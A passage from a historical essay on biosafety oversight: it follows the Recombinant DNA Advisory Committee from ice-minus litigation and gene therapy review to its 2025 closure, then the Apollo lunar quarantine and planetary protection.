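By 1982 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had exempted most laboratory gene splicing from its rules, and the epidemic that biologists had feared in 1974 looked very unlikely. The committee remained at NIH under the same name until 2019. It turned its attention to the use of recombinant DNA in factories, fields and hospitals, where its authority was weaker or other agencies also claimed jurisdiction.

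### Voluntary compliance by industry

Most companies without NIH grants followed the Guidelines voluntarily. Open defiance might have revived the bills that Congress had dropped in the late 1970s, and local law already bound companies in places such as Cambridge. Around 1980 Genentech and Eli Lilly, which were developing insulin made by bacteria, asked the committee for permission to grow engineered organisms in volumes above the ten-litre limit. The committee discussed some industrial requests in closed session to protect trade secrets.

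This arrangement gave NIH information it could not have demanded. But NIH had no power to inspect a private plant and no grant to withdraw if a firm broke its word, so it relied largely on what companies told it. The risk was probably small while the organisms were weakened bacteria in steel tanks, but it was harder to judge once researchers wanted to release engineered organisms outdoors.

### The ice-minus case

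The 1976 Guidelines had banned the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment, but the revised version let the NIH director make exceptions on the committee's advice. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant pathologists at the University of California, Berkeley, asked for one. They worked with *Pseudomonas syringae*, a common leaf bacterium with a surface protein that helps ice form just below freezing. After deleting the gene for this protein, they hoped the altered "ice-minus" bacteria would crowd out the ordinary ones and protect crops from frost. Natural strains without the protein already existed, which made the test look fairly safe. The committee supported the first version of the proposal only narrowly, and the director postponed a decision. The researchers then reduced the number of test sites, and NIH approved the plan in 1983.

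The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued with other organizations. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the test as the most imminent of three releases that NIH had approved. The Berkeley team planned to apply the bacteria to a row of potatoes in northern California around May 25, 1984. The plaintiffs wanted to stop all releases of this kind, and the court blocked the potato test and further NIH approvals.

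An appeals court narrowed this order on February 27, 1985, lifting the general ban but keeping the one on the potato test. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the judges held that NIH had not adequately assessed whether the test needed an environmental impact statement. They especially criticized how little NIH had done to examine whether the bacteria would spread beyond the plot.

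The court did not find the experiment dangerous, but the ruling still counts seriously against the committee, because its job was to think through unfamiliar hazards in advance and it had left little analysis of an obvious one. Its scientific members came mostly from laboratory biology, and few knew much about ecology. The scientists at Asilomar had similarly lacked experience with epidemics.

The case also exposed the gap in NIH's authority, since companies did not need its approval. The environmental statute applies to decisions by federal agencies, so a court could stop a university's test by faulting NIH's approval of it, but could not stop a company's test that way if NIH had not approved it. The foundation next asked the district court to stop NIH from approving releases by private firms, but the court refused on June 25, 1985. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that the judge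 held NIH could review such proposals but did not have to.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was already starting to fill this gap. It treated the frost-preventing bacteria as a pesticide, which gave it legal power over companies. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, the federal judge Hogan (1986) considered the foundation's challenge to an experimental permit that EPA had issued to Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California company. EPA then learned that the company had earlier injected the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission. It suspended the permit and fined the company, neither of which NIH could have done.

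The company and the Berkeley researchers ran their outdoor tests in April 1987, and monitoring found little spread beyond the plots. The Berkeley team's test had been delayed by almost three years. NIH might have avoided much of that delay by doing a proper environmental assessment in 1983.

### The 1986 Coordinated Framework

In June 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. The Framework concluded that existing laws were largely sufficient and that Congress did not need to create a biotechnology regulator. It also called for agencies to judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, whether or not its maker had used gene splicing.

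| Agency | Main responsibility | Basis of its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Drugs, medical devices and food | Food and drug law |
| Department of Agriculture | Engineered plants that might act as pests; animal vaccines | Plant-pest and veterinary law |
| EPA | Microbial pesticides and some other engineered microbes | Pesticide and chemicals law |
| NIH | Research at institutions that it funds | Funding condition |

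This largely solved the problem of limited authority over commercial products, because FDA, EPA and the Department of Agriculture could issue binding orders to companies. But officials had to fit new products into old legal categories. FDA, for example, reviewed a fast-growing engineered salmon under the rules for animal drugs, on the theory that the added DNA was the drug. It approved the fish in 2015, about two decades after the developer first approached the agency.

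The change left the committee unsure of its role. Morgan's *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* described a panel whose original charter no longer matched the technology. Biologists had found new ways to make DNA and put it into cells, and other agencies were moving to regulate the experiments. Opponents also had less success in court. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989), as reported by ELR, a court ruled that NIH did not need a new impact statement for its revised Guidelines, because new developments had not raised the environmental risks beyond those NIH had already considered.

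### A second career in gene therapy

The committee found new work in human gene therapy, in which doctors put genes into a patient's cells to treat disease. According to a timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), a presidential commission proposed changes to the oversight of gene splicing in its 1982 report, *Splicing Life*. The committee responded in 1984 by setting up a working group on gene therapy, which the following year produced its "Points to Consider", a list of questions for researchers to answer before treating anyone.

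The questions included what animal tests had shown, how patients would be chosen and what the researchers would tell them. The committee would consider changes to a patient's body cells, but it declined to consider deliberate changes that children could inherit. It reviewed each protocol, the detailed plan for a trial, in public. The university's biosafety committee and its institutional review board, which protects research participants, also reviewed each one.

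Nobody had yet run an approved gene therapy trial, so the committee was again working ahead of any demonstrated harm. Its authority depended on NIH funding, so it had more control over the early trials, which took place at NIH or at universities with NIH grants, than it had had over industry. In 1988 it approved its first clinical protocol, which used an inserted gene to track cells in the body rather than to treat disease. The investigators had been reluctant to supply safety information that reviewers requested, and the approval was controversial. In 1990 doctors performed the first approved gene transfer in a child with severe combined immunodeficiency, an inherited disease that leaves the body almost defenceless against infection.

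FDA had decided in 1984 to regulate gene therapy products, so researchers faced two federal reviews. Patients with fatal illnesses had little time to wait for reviews, and in 1992 NIH created a "compassionate use" exemption that let individuals receive treatment without the usual protocol review. Three years later the agencies agreed that FDA would take over protocol review and that they would jointly choose which protocols the committee should discuss in public. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee in 1996. After objections he kept a smaller committee, which from 1997 could only advise, while FDA alone approved trials. Researchers at NIH-funded institutions still had to report serious adverse events, including deaths, to both NIH and FDA.

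### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase, a liver enzyme that helps the body dispose of ammonia. He controlled the condition with a strict diet and medicine. In September 1999 he joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which he knew would not cure him. Researchers infused a weakened adenovirus into the artery that supplies the liver. The virus, a relative of viruses that cause colds, carried a working copy of the gene for the enzyme. He had a massive immune reaction and died four days after the infusion.

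The committee and FDA had both reviewed the trial. The committee examined the protocol in 1995, while it still had a say in approval, and some members worried about sending the virus straight to the livers of people who were not seriously ill. It supported the trial after the researchers agreed to inject the virus into the general bloodstream. FDA later had them return to the liver artery, reasoning that most of the virus would end up in the liver anyway, and nobody told the committee. We can't know whether the other route would have saved Gelsinger, and FDA's reasoning was plausible. But the work was divided so poorly that one body could reverse a safety condition set by the other without consulting it.

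After the death, the FDA found that earlier participants had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the researchers should have stopped and consulted the agency. The consent form also omitted the deaths of monkeys given high doses of a similar virus. These findings matter more than the dispute over the route, because the earlier participants' reactions were direct evidence that the treatment could injure the liver.

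NIH then asked researchers across the country who were using adenoviruses for their records of serious adverse events. They sent in 691, of which 652, or 94 per cent, had not reached NIH as promptly as the Guidelines required. Many participants in these trials had advanced cancer or other grave illnesses, so the therapy may not have caused most of the events, but NIH could not compare reactions across trials without knowing about them. According to the Institute of Medicine's timeline, the committee's minutes began to include summary tables of adverse event reports in 1997, but the tables could hardly show members a pattern when so few reports were coming in.

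In 2000, FDA responded by announcing a plan to monitor gene therapy trials more closely, and NIH responded by moving the committee's review ahead of the local reviews, so that universities would have its advice before approving a trial. In 2004, NIH opened GeMCRIS, a public database of gene therapy trials. NIH's changes were sensible, but it made them after a death and long after it had first required the reports.

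### The end of case-by-case review

By the 2010s, researchers had run gene therapy trials for two decades, and NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether the committee's special review was still worthwhile. The Institute advised NIH to stop routine case-by-case review and have the committee review only exceptional protocols, such as those that used a new kind of vector in people for the first time and that other reviewers could not adequately assess. NIH adopted this approach in 2016, and the committee publicly reviewed few individual protocols after that.

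On April 26, 2019, NIH ended the individual reviews and stopped requiring researchers to send it gene therapy protocols, annual reports and adverse event reports (NIH, 2019). It argued that FDA already received the same material and had begun to license gene therapies, and that there was "not sufficient evidence to justify the unique oversight" of this field. NIH's biosafety rules continued to apply, and local biosafety committees still had to review the trials.

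NIH had received 43 public comments, most of them mixed. Some respondents said that local committees lacked the expertise to judge clinical trials and had relied on the national committee's public discussions. NIH replied that biosafety review had always been the local committees' responsibility and that they could bring in outside experts. Others pointed out that gene editing was raising new questions and that neither FDA nor local committees offered the same open forum. One commenter questioned what the low number of reviews since 2016 showed, suggesting that members might have chosen more protocols if NIH had given them the chance. This objection is fair, because a low number of reviews is weak evidence of low need when members did not control their access to protocols.

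The notice also removed the committee's duties from the Guidelines and left them to its charter, the document that establishes a federal advisory committee. Some respondents thought the Guidelines protected those duties better. NIH replied that charters were the normal place for them. It renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, or NExTRAC, and gave it a broader role discussing emerging biotechnologies. GeMCRIS received no further updates.

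### A committee with a charter and no clear future

NExTRAC reported on subjects such as gene drives, genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. In May 2025 NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, told its members by email that he was closing it, according to a STAT report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Abrams (2026), in *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, dates the termination to June and cites a federal database that lists cost-cutting as the reason.

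In September, however, Bhattacharya announced the committee's re-establishment in NIH's *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025), where he called its activities "in the public interest". He scheduled a meeting for September 29. NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) began with recognition of the committee's accomplishments, followed by a draft report on involving the public in clinical research. STAT reported that this meeting would be the members' last. Abrams recounts that Bhattacharya told them the closure did "not represent a diminished commitment by me to seek advice".

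NIH's web page for the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) still listed a chair and thirteen other members in late August 2026. The page also carried a charter filed on September 24, 2025, which lapses after two years unless NIH renews it. The committee seems to exist legally but to have no continuing work. The most likely explanation is that NIH revived it to finish its report, which appeared in November 2025.

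Closing the committee would save little. Its charter puts the annual cost at about $421,000, made up of $208,490 plus $212,369 for staff. The decision was part of a much wider reduction. Abrams counts 75 advisory committees that the Department of Health and Human Services terminated in 2025, 49 of them at NIH, though most of the NIH ones evaluated grant applications. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) quotes a White House statement that the dissolved committees across the government were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", but the White House did not explain why it had ended particular ones.

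### The draft that would replace the Guidelines

While the committee was winding down, NIH began to rewrite the rules it had created. In *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight* (September 9, 2025), Bhattacharya promised to cover risks beyond gene splicing and to reduce the burden on research that had proved low-risk. NIH held six regional listening sessions and received more than 200 comments, according to its web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. It published a draft policy on August 19, 2026, and took comments until October 19. NIH had not issued a final version by early December 2026, so the existing Guidelines remained in force. The new policy would take effect six months after NIH finalized it.

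The largest change is in scope. The Guidelines cover research that uses recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they can apply to work with a harmless engineered bacterium but not to work with a dangerous natural virus. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves natural disease agents, genetically modified cells or organisms, toxins or prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease). It leaves out outdoor releases, the subject of the Heckler case, and modified plants. Gain-of-function research falls under a separate federal policy.

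The fears of 1974 had therefore shaped which experiments the rules covered for half a century. Regulating by technique made sense when gene splicing was new and its risks were unknown, but less so once the technique was routine and the danger of an experiment depended mainly on the organism. This was already fairly clear when the committee relaxed its rules for K-12.

The draft would give local committees somewhat more discretion. NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026) shows that they could lower containment for moderate-risk organisms without NIH's approval, which they now need. NIH would still have to approve the first such request for the most dangerous groups of organisms. A committee could also let one member or a small group approve certain low-risk experiments.

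In return, institutions would have to publish more about accidents. NIH currently releases incident reports through freedom-of-information procedures, but the draft would require institutions to post them on public websites, including reports of minor incidents that they need not send to NIH. The draft also provides for a national centre to independently collect and analyse data on accidents and near misses. It could find patterns that no single laboratory would notice, but it would need a way to detect laboratories that fail to report, as the missing gene therapy reports showed.

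The draft still makes compliance a condition of NIH funding and only encourages institutions without that funding to follow the same principles. A company without NIH support would therefore be in much the same position as in 1976, unless another law applied to its work.

### Adaptation or survival past its purpose

One favourable reading of the committee's history after 1982 is that it dealt with new risks until stronger agencies were ready and then handed them over. This fits the outdoor releases fairly well, because EPA and the Department of Agriculture had powers over companies that NIH lacked, and the Heckler case had shown that the committee was poorly equipped for ecological questions. In gene therapy, the committee developed public standards before the first approved trial, and FDA, which had the power to stop trials, later took over. After children in a French trial developed leukaemia,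 FDA temporarily halted American trials that used similar viruses in blood stem cells in 2003, and it eased the restrictions later that year.

Gelsinger's death supports a harsher view, that the committee lasted too long and still missed the harm that did occur, but it does not show that the committee had no useful purpose left. The researchers were responsible for reporting the earlier liver reactions, and FDA had the authority to act on them. The committee might have provided a second check if NIH had received reports from all the trials and someone had compared them. But NIH had given up its power to approve trials and barely enforced the reporting rule it kept, so it had little ability to carry out its duty to watch for harm.

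The handover also left out public debate of planned trials before the first patient received the treatment, which the committee had held since the 1980s. FDA cannot routinely hold such debates because it generally has to keep information about unapproved treatments confidential. NIH said in 2019 that NExTRAC would continue to provide a public forum, though for broader trends rather than individual trials. In 2025, NIH announced that it was closing that forum.

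## The Apollo quarantine and the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination

The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination oversaw quarantine for the Apollo Moon landings of 1969 to 1972. Back contamination means harm to Earth from organisms brought back from space. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had little power over anyone who took no NIH money. The Apollo committee looked much stronger on paper, because some of its member agencies had the legal power to keep lunar material, and possibly the astronauts, out of the United States.

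Few scientists expected to find life on the Moon, which has no air or liquid water and whose surface is exposed to intense radiation. But in 1960 the Space Science Board, a National Academy of Sciences panel that advised NASA, pointed out that microbes might be well preserved a short distance below the surface, where it was cold and the rock blocked radiation. In *When Biospheres Collide*, a NASA history, Meltzer (2011) recounts that the astronomer Carl Sagan warned in 1962 of a remote possibility that explorers would bring home organisms able to destroy life on Earth. European explorers had carried diseases to the Americas that killed much of the population there. A lunar microbe could do enormous damage even without causing disease, by multiplying in Earth's milder conditions and crowding out native life. Nobody could put an upper limit on the harm, so even a very small probability seemed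 to justify some expense.

### From the first warnings to a committee

NASA did almost nothing about these warnings for several years. Compton's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* (1989), another NASA history, explains that the danger seemed remote, few biologists took an interest in space, and nobody at the agency spoke for the life sciences. When Senator Margaret Chase Smith raised the subject at a budget hearing in 1963, NASA promised studies but didn't follow through. Its geologists worried mostly that Earth's air and microbes would spoil the Moon rocks. In early 1964 they proposed a small receiving laboratory with a vacuum chamber but no quarantine.

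That July the Space Science Board brought NASA together with health, agriculture and wildlife officials and the Army's biological laboratories. The participants concluded that nobody could rationally rule out life on the Moon, and that failing to find it would not prove its absence. An anonymous reader at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston pencilled "Like witches" beside the second conclusion. The participants wanted the astronauts quarantined for at least three weeks and the samples kept behind "absolute biological barriers".

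The two sides debated the question in Houston in September 1965. Elbert King, a NASA geologist, said that vacuum, ultraviolet light and extreme temperatures must have sterilized the lunar surface, so only samples from deeper down needed strict isolation. James Goddard, who headed the Communicable Disease Center (now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention), asked whether anyone could be certain that no microbe survived in some sheltered spot, and nobody could. Goddard thought an effective quarantine would be worthwhile even if it cost $50 million. NASA's staff then asked whether the Public Health Service, to which the center belonged, would admit Apollo astronauts who had been isolated no more than earlier crews returning from Earth orbit. Service officials said emphatically that it would not.

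This threat had more effect than five years of scientific advice. In November NASA's deputy administrator proposed a joint advisory committee, and in January 1966 the agency began setting up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination.

### What the committee could veto

Compton lists eleven original members. Five came from NASA, three from the Public Health Service, and one each from the Department of Agriculture, the Department of the Interior and the National Academy of Sciences. The chairman was David Sencer, Goddard's successor at the Communicable Disease Center. NASA had asked for policy advice, but the committee's job soon grew. It approved the quarantine procedures, decided whether the receiving laboratory was safe to use, and certified that NASA had met the conditions for releasing people and samples.

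The legal powers belonged to the committee's member agencies. The Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, could make and enforce rules to keep communicable disease out of the country, and the Department of Agriculture had similar powers to protect crops and livestock. NASA negotiated for more than 18 months to prevent any single agency from being able to stop a Moon landing. In an agreement signed on August 24, 1967, the agencies promised to take no action that might affect the lunar programme, such as refusing to let the astronauts in, unless every agency on the committee recommended it. Because NASA was on the committee, it could block any such action.

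In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might compromise containment, unless the action was necessary for mission safety. Meltzer points out that NASA could have described almost anything it wanted to do as necessary to protect a crew or spacecraft.

The committee could still refuse to certify the laboratory, and in April 1969 Sencer told NASA that the Public Health Service was preparing to quarantine the lunar material elsewhere if the laboratory did not pass. But certification relied heavily on trust. A team inspected the laboratory once, in May 1969, and listed the changes it needed. NASA then certified that it had made them, and the committee signed off without a second inspection.

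Legally, the committee was between an advisory committee and a regulator. Its approval mattered, but its members had agreed not to use their strongest powers without NASA's consent.

### The planned chain of containment

The plan began on the Moon, where the astronauts would brush dust from their spacesuits and leave their outer boots and backpacks behind. Before rejoining the command module, the capsule that would carry them home, they would vacuum the lunar lander. While the two craft were docked, the capsule's air pressure would be slightly higher than the lander's so that air flowed into the lander. On the way back, the crew would keep vacuuming and wiping the cabin.

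After splashdown in the Pacific, the astronauts would put on biological isolation garments, coveralls with respirators to filter their breath. A helicopter would take them to the aircraft carrier USS Hornet, where they would enter the Mobile Quarantine Facility, a converted Airstream trailer. Fans kept the air pressure inside lower than outside, so that any leak would draw air in, and filters cleaned the exhaust. The trailer, with the crew inside, would go by ship to Hawaii, by cargo plane to Houston and by truck to the Lunar Receiving Laboratory.

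The Lunar Receiving Laboratory was the most expensive part of the quarantine. It was originally designed to cover roughly 86,000 square feet, and it had living quarters, rooms full of test animals and a large vacuum chamber for opening the sample boxes. NASA asked Congress for $9.1 million to build it and got $8.1 million. The laboratory had to keep Earth's microbes away from the rocks and any lunar microbes away from Earth, and these aims could conflict. For example, the nitrogen-filled cabinets that NASA used for samples from later missions ran at slightly above atmospheric pressure, so a leak would have blown outward, which protected the rocks but could have exposed the staff.

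The astronauts could leave quarantine if they stayed healthy for 21 days, but any unexplained illness would probably extend their stay. The lunar samples had to pass biological tests, which planners first expected to take 30 days, though by April 1969 the schedule allowed about 60. Staff would try to grow microbes from the dust and would expose mice, quail, fish, oysters, cockroaches and seedlings to it. To keep the work manageable, the committee accepted a suggestion from Wolf Vishniac, the biologist who represented the National Academy of Sciences, to look only for infectious organisms rather than for life in general.

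Geologists wanted these tests to use as little rock as possible. The biologists estimated that they needed 1.2 kilograms, about 5 per cent of the expected load, for a desired reliability of 0.999. If microbes are scattered at random with an average of *d* per gram, the chance that *m* grams contain at least one is 1 − e^(−*dm*), which reaches 0.999 when *dm* is about 6.9. So 1.2 kilograms would almost certainly include an organism that occurred on average once in every 174 grams. But if staff divided the rock equally among ten kinds of test, an organism would have to be ten times as common to be as likely to appear in each test's share. To be detected, it would also have to grow in the culture or visibly affect one of the chosen species.

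### The splashdown dispute

The committee originally wanted a crane to lift the closed capsule onto the carrier, so the crew could walk through a sealed tunnel into the trailer. NASA's recovery engineers objected because the cabin would quickly become dangerously hot in tropical water unless a fan drew in outside air. An aircraft carrier was also hard to manoeuvre beside a small capsule, which could swing into the hull if the crane caught it on the side of a swell. In eight-foot swells, the load on the crane might reach 44,000 pounds, above its 32,000-pound limit. NASA therefore decided that the astronauts would open the hatch and climb out at sea.

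In October 1966 the committee accepted this because the lithium hydroxide canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin air also trapped dust. NASA estimated that the canisters caught 43 to 50 per cent of particles on each pass and that the air went through them every eight minutes. At the lower rate, only about 0.4 per cent of the airborne particles would be left after ten passes, or 80 minutes, and the trip home took more than two days. The arithmetic was correct but left out dust that stuck to the walls, the equipment and the crew's clothes.

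The committee reopened the question in February 1968, partly because scientists outside the government were worried. It asked for a biological filter on the vent that the capsule would use after landing. NASA calculated that a filter that stopped 99.9 per cent of bacteria would cut the airflow by about 83 per cent. To compensate, the capsule would need a 325-watt fan instead of its 15-watt one, and the change would add about 470 pounds. Vishniac suggested that swimmers could attach a filter and a powered fan from outside before anyone opened the hatch. NASA rejected this as too dangerous for the swimmers in rough seas.

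The capsule would also leak earlier, during its descent, when it vented to the atmosphere at 10,000 feet. The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002), which reviewed Apollo to prepare for samples from Mars, reports that engineers found a filter for this vent would weigh 30 pounds. They considered that too heavy and went ahead without one.

On April 7, 1969, Sencer complained to NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, that opening the capsule at sea violated the whole idea of containment. Compton writes that the committee had considered recommending a delay to the first landing but decided against it. It asked for a filter on all later missions, and on the first only if this would not delay the launch. In May it accepted NASA's procedures for Apollo 11. Before the flight, NASA improved the April plan, which had the astronauts putting on their isolation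 garments in the raft. Under the final plan, a swimmer threw the garments into the cabin and closed the hatch while the astronauts dressed.

Apollo 11 splashed down on July 24, 1969. The capsule had vented on the way down, and its interior was open to the ocean air when the crew climbed out. John Rummel, later NASA's planetary protection officer, told the Deccan Herald that if the capsule had carried lunar organisms able to reproduce in the ocean, "we would have been toast".

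### Leaks and exposures in the laboratory

The laboratory also had serious problems, and NASA knew about many of them before the flight. Inspectors listed 72 mandatory changes in December 1968. During a month-long rehearsal the following spring, the gloves that staff used to handle samples inside sealed cabinets kept developing holes. The autoclaves, which sterilized items before they left the sealed area, had been malfunctioning since at least the previous September. Test plants and animals died for no apparent reason. The technical staff thought another rehearsal in June went no better, but the temporary director called it a success and declared the laboratory ready. Officials signed the last readiness certificate less than 24 hours before splashdown.

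The failures continued after the samples arrived. Gloves ruptured, and a leaking autoclave line sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* (Degroot, 2023), an archival study in the history journal Isis, describes many such incidents. According to the Deccan Herald's account of the study, 24 workers were exposed to lunar material in the weeks after Apollo 11 and had to go into quarantine.

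The plan called for isolating exposed workers, so this number does not mean that 24 people carried lunar dust out into Houston. Isolation might have contained an infection if everyone had cooperated, but not everyone did. When a glove tore during work on the Apollo 12 samples, eleven people entered quarantine, while others who had been exposed left before the guards arrived. The National Research Council says that many breaches went unreported. Many of the scientists and technicians were sure that the Moon was sterile and saw little point in strict rules in Houston after the capsule had been opened in the Pacific.

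The emergency rules were also weak because they put preserving human life ahead of quarantine. NASA listed this priority among the programme's basic assumptions, alongside the assumption that hazardous microorganisms existed on the Moon. If an astronaut became too ill for the laboratory's doctors to treat, NASA planned to break quarantine and move him, even though a severe unexplained illness was exactly what the quarantine was supposed to contain.

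### What officials knew and told the public

Degroot's most serious charge is that NASA officials publicly said they could protect Earth from lunar microbes while knowing that they probably could not. The scientists at the 1964 conference had agreed that quarantine was necessary but would probably fail, and that it might at best slow the spread of a lunar microbe until researchers found a countermeasure. According to the Deccan Herald, Degroot's archival work shows that NASA officials also understood that their precautions would probably fail against a real lunar pathogen.

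Many Americans were anxious about this in 1969. The Hong Kong flu pandemic had recently killed tens of thousands of them, and Michael Crichton's bestseller *The Andromeda Strain* was about a deadly microbe from space. NASA said in a press release that "all precautions are being taken". Committee members had told reporters some of what they knew about the splashdown dispute, but Degroot found that the laboratory's containment failures stayed "largely hidden from the public".

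Officials could fairly have said that they thought the danger extremely small, and that the quarantine would reduce it but had known gaps. By promising much more, they denied people outside the programme a chance to object to a risk that everyone on Earth shared. The secrecy also makes this case different from gene splicing, where the public record let critics see and challenge most of the arguments.

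### Why the schedule and the crew came first

The committee had formal authority to withhold certification, which might have delayed a project as prominent as Apollo. Otherwise, it could ask for improvements and hope that NASA agreed. It had no good way to impose a modest penalty for a missing filter. Vishniac wrote that Apollo was "moving at a pace which we can not stop".

The committee also started too late. By 1968, when it reopened the splashdown question, NASA was committed to its mission plan and any added weight was a problem. George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight office, had admitted to Congress in 1966 that the agency should have recognized the need for the receiving laboratory in 1961 rather than 1964. If engineers had known about the requirement in 1961, they might have designed a capsule that could stay sealed in the water, or one with a stronger lifting point.

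The danger to the crew was real, and NASA's staff knew the astronauts personally. Hardly any of them believed in lunar germs. Meltzer concludes that the agency consistently put protecting the crew from a fairly likely accident ahead of protecting the world from a very unlikely one. Whether that was right depends on the numbers. Suppose that hoisting the closed capsule carried a 1 per cent chance of killing all three astronauts, or 0.03 expected deaths. The world had about 3.6 billion people in 1969, so hoisting would have saved lives on average if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about one in 120 billion. Nobody could say whether it would have, and it's reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on probabilities this small. Still, a strong belief that the Moon was sterile was not enough to settle whether to hoist the capsule.

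Crew safety also only partly explains the decision, because postponing the flight would not have endangered anyone. NASA could have delayed the first landing by a few months and still met President Kennedy's deadline of the end of the decade, since Apollo 12 flew in November 1969. A delay would have left little room for a failed attempt, and engineers might not have finished the changes in time. The committee never tested whether a delay would work, because it chose not to recommend one.

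### The end of quarantine

NASA dropped the quarantine in stages as results came in. Tests on the first samples found no lunar organisms, and some plants grew faster in the dust. In January 1970, after two landings, the committee recommended that NASA stop quarantining crews but keep testing samples. The Space Science Board reviewed the recommendation the next month and generally agreed, but wanted quarantine for Apollo 13, which was heading for the highlands rather than the flat plains where the first two crews had landed. An explosion on board kept that crew from landing. Compton explains that NASA kept the quarantine requirement for Apollo 14 because that crew was to drill a deep core that might differ from surface samples.

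NASA ended crew and sample quarantine in April 1971, after tests on material from three missions had found nothing. The committee continued through Apollo 17, the last landing, in 1972.

The process for ending the quarantine worked well. The reviewers asked whether each new landing site could hold something that the earlier ones did not, and they dropped the rule 21 months after the first landing. NIH took two years just to revise its gene-splicing rules after recognizing that they were too strict. The Apollo committee had an easier job because it dealt with a handful of flights by a single agency and had planned the decisive tests in advance.

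### How much protection the quarantine gave

Defenders of the programme can say that the danger was tiny and that NASA made a real effort to guard against it. The agency built a laboratory unlike any before it, hired outside biologists to write a 547-page test procedure, and went to considerable trouble to change its recovery plans. NASA long ignored the warnings of 1960 and 1962, but it took the problem seriously from 1965. The National Research Council is therefore too generous in crediting the agency with accepting the need for protection as soon as outside experts drew attention to it.

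Officials also had more reason to think the risk was small than they recognized. In the 1966 hearings, Representative James Fulton argued that Earth had already received material from space, since meteoroids had been hitting it all along. Mueller replied that the heat of entry would have destroyed anything living. But in her foreword to Meltzer's book, Cassie Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, describes finding live laboratory animals in wreckage from the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up during re-entry in 2003. Well-shielded organisms can evidently survive a violent entry, so Fulton's objection was stronger than Mueller allowed.

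Critics argue that the quarantine would have failed if the hazard had been real, and they are largely right. The National Research Council wrote that the programme "would have to be judged a failure", because any lethal lunar microbes would have infected Earth in both the Pacific and Houston. IFLScience quotes Degroot: "The quarantine protocol looked like a success only because it was not needed." Jordan Bimm, a historian of science, called the quarantine "planetary protection security theatre".

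The quarantine's value depended on the kind of organism, so calling it "theatre" goes too far if that implies nothing in it could have helped. If a microbe had infected the astronauts and spread only from person to person, three weeks of isolation would probably have given doctors a chance to notice it before it reached the public, provided that nobody became ill enough to trigger the emergency rule. The trailer and the laboratory would have been useless against an organism that could live in seawater, because it would have escaped before the crew reached the ship.

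## Planetary protection after Apollo

Planetary protection means keeping space missions from carrying living things from one world to another. After NASA dropped the lunar quarantine in 1971, most of the work concerned forward contamination, in which a mission carries Earth organisms to another world. A treaty obliges governments to prevent it, an international committee of scientists writes guidance, and a NASA officer applies that guidance to the agency's own missions. These arrangements date from the 1960s and still operate, although nobody has seen the harm they are meant to prevent.

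That harm would mainly be a loss to science. Bacteria from a lander might spread on Mars and destroy native organisms before anyone could study them, or a later mission might mistake the bacteria for Martian life. Contamination can be hard to recognize even in a laboratory on Earth. In 1969 the Apollo 12 crew brought back a camera from Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had been on the Moon for two and a half years, and scientists grew a common human mouth bacterium from it. For decades people cited this as proof that bacteria could survive on the Moon, but later researchers concluded that the bacterium had probably got into the camera during handling on Earth.

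### A treaty, a committee and an officer

The National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) traces the international effort to 1956, a year before the first satellite. In 1958, after a panel had asked for a code of conduct for space missions, a council of the world's scientific unions founded the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR). Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made planetary protection a legal duty, obliging states to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" and to avoid damage to Earth from extraterrestrial matter. But the treaty doesn't define harmful contamination or name anyone to judge it.

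COSPAR's policy provides the detailed rules, but it is a "voluntary and non-legally binding standard" (COSPAR, 2026), so a government can depart from it and argue that it has still met the treaty. The panel that maintains the policy includes university scientists and staff from the American, European, Chinese, Russian, Indian and Japanese space agencies. Agencies are more likely to follow rules that their own staff helped to write, but they are also well placed to resist inconvenient ones.

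NASA created the post of Planetary Quarantine Officer in August 1963. A 1969 regulation let the officer arrest and quarantine anyone "extraterrestrially exposed" at the Houston space centre, according to *From Contamination to Sterilization to Quarantine to Protection* (Rummel and Coward, 2022). The power was probably unenforceable, and NASA stopped using the word "quarantine" mainly out of embarrassment over it.

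The planetary protection officer now has more practical powers than the Apollo committee, which had to rely on NASA's assurance that it had repaired the receiving laboratory. Under NASA's *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021), the officer reviews each mission's classification, checks its plans and takes independent samples from spacecraft and clean rooms. But the rules bind only NASA staff and the contractors and partners whose agreements include them.

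### How the probability method worked

In 1959 NASA ordered the sterilization of every payload that might hit another world. Its engineers soon realized that conditions harsh enough to kill every microbe would also ruin the equipment, so the agency began to consider how much risk of contamination was acceptable.

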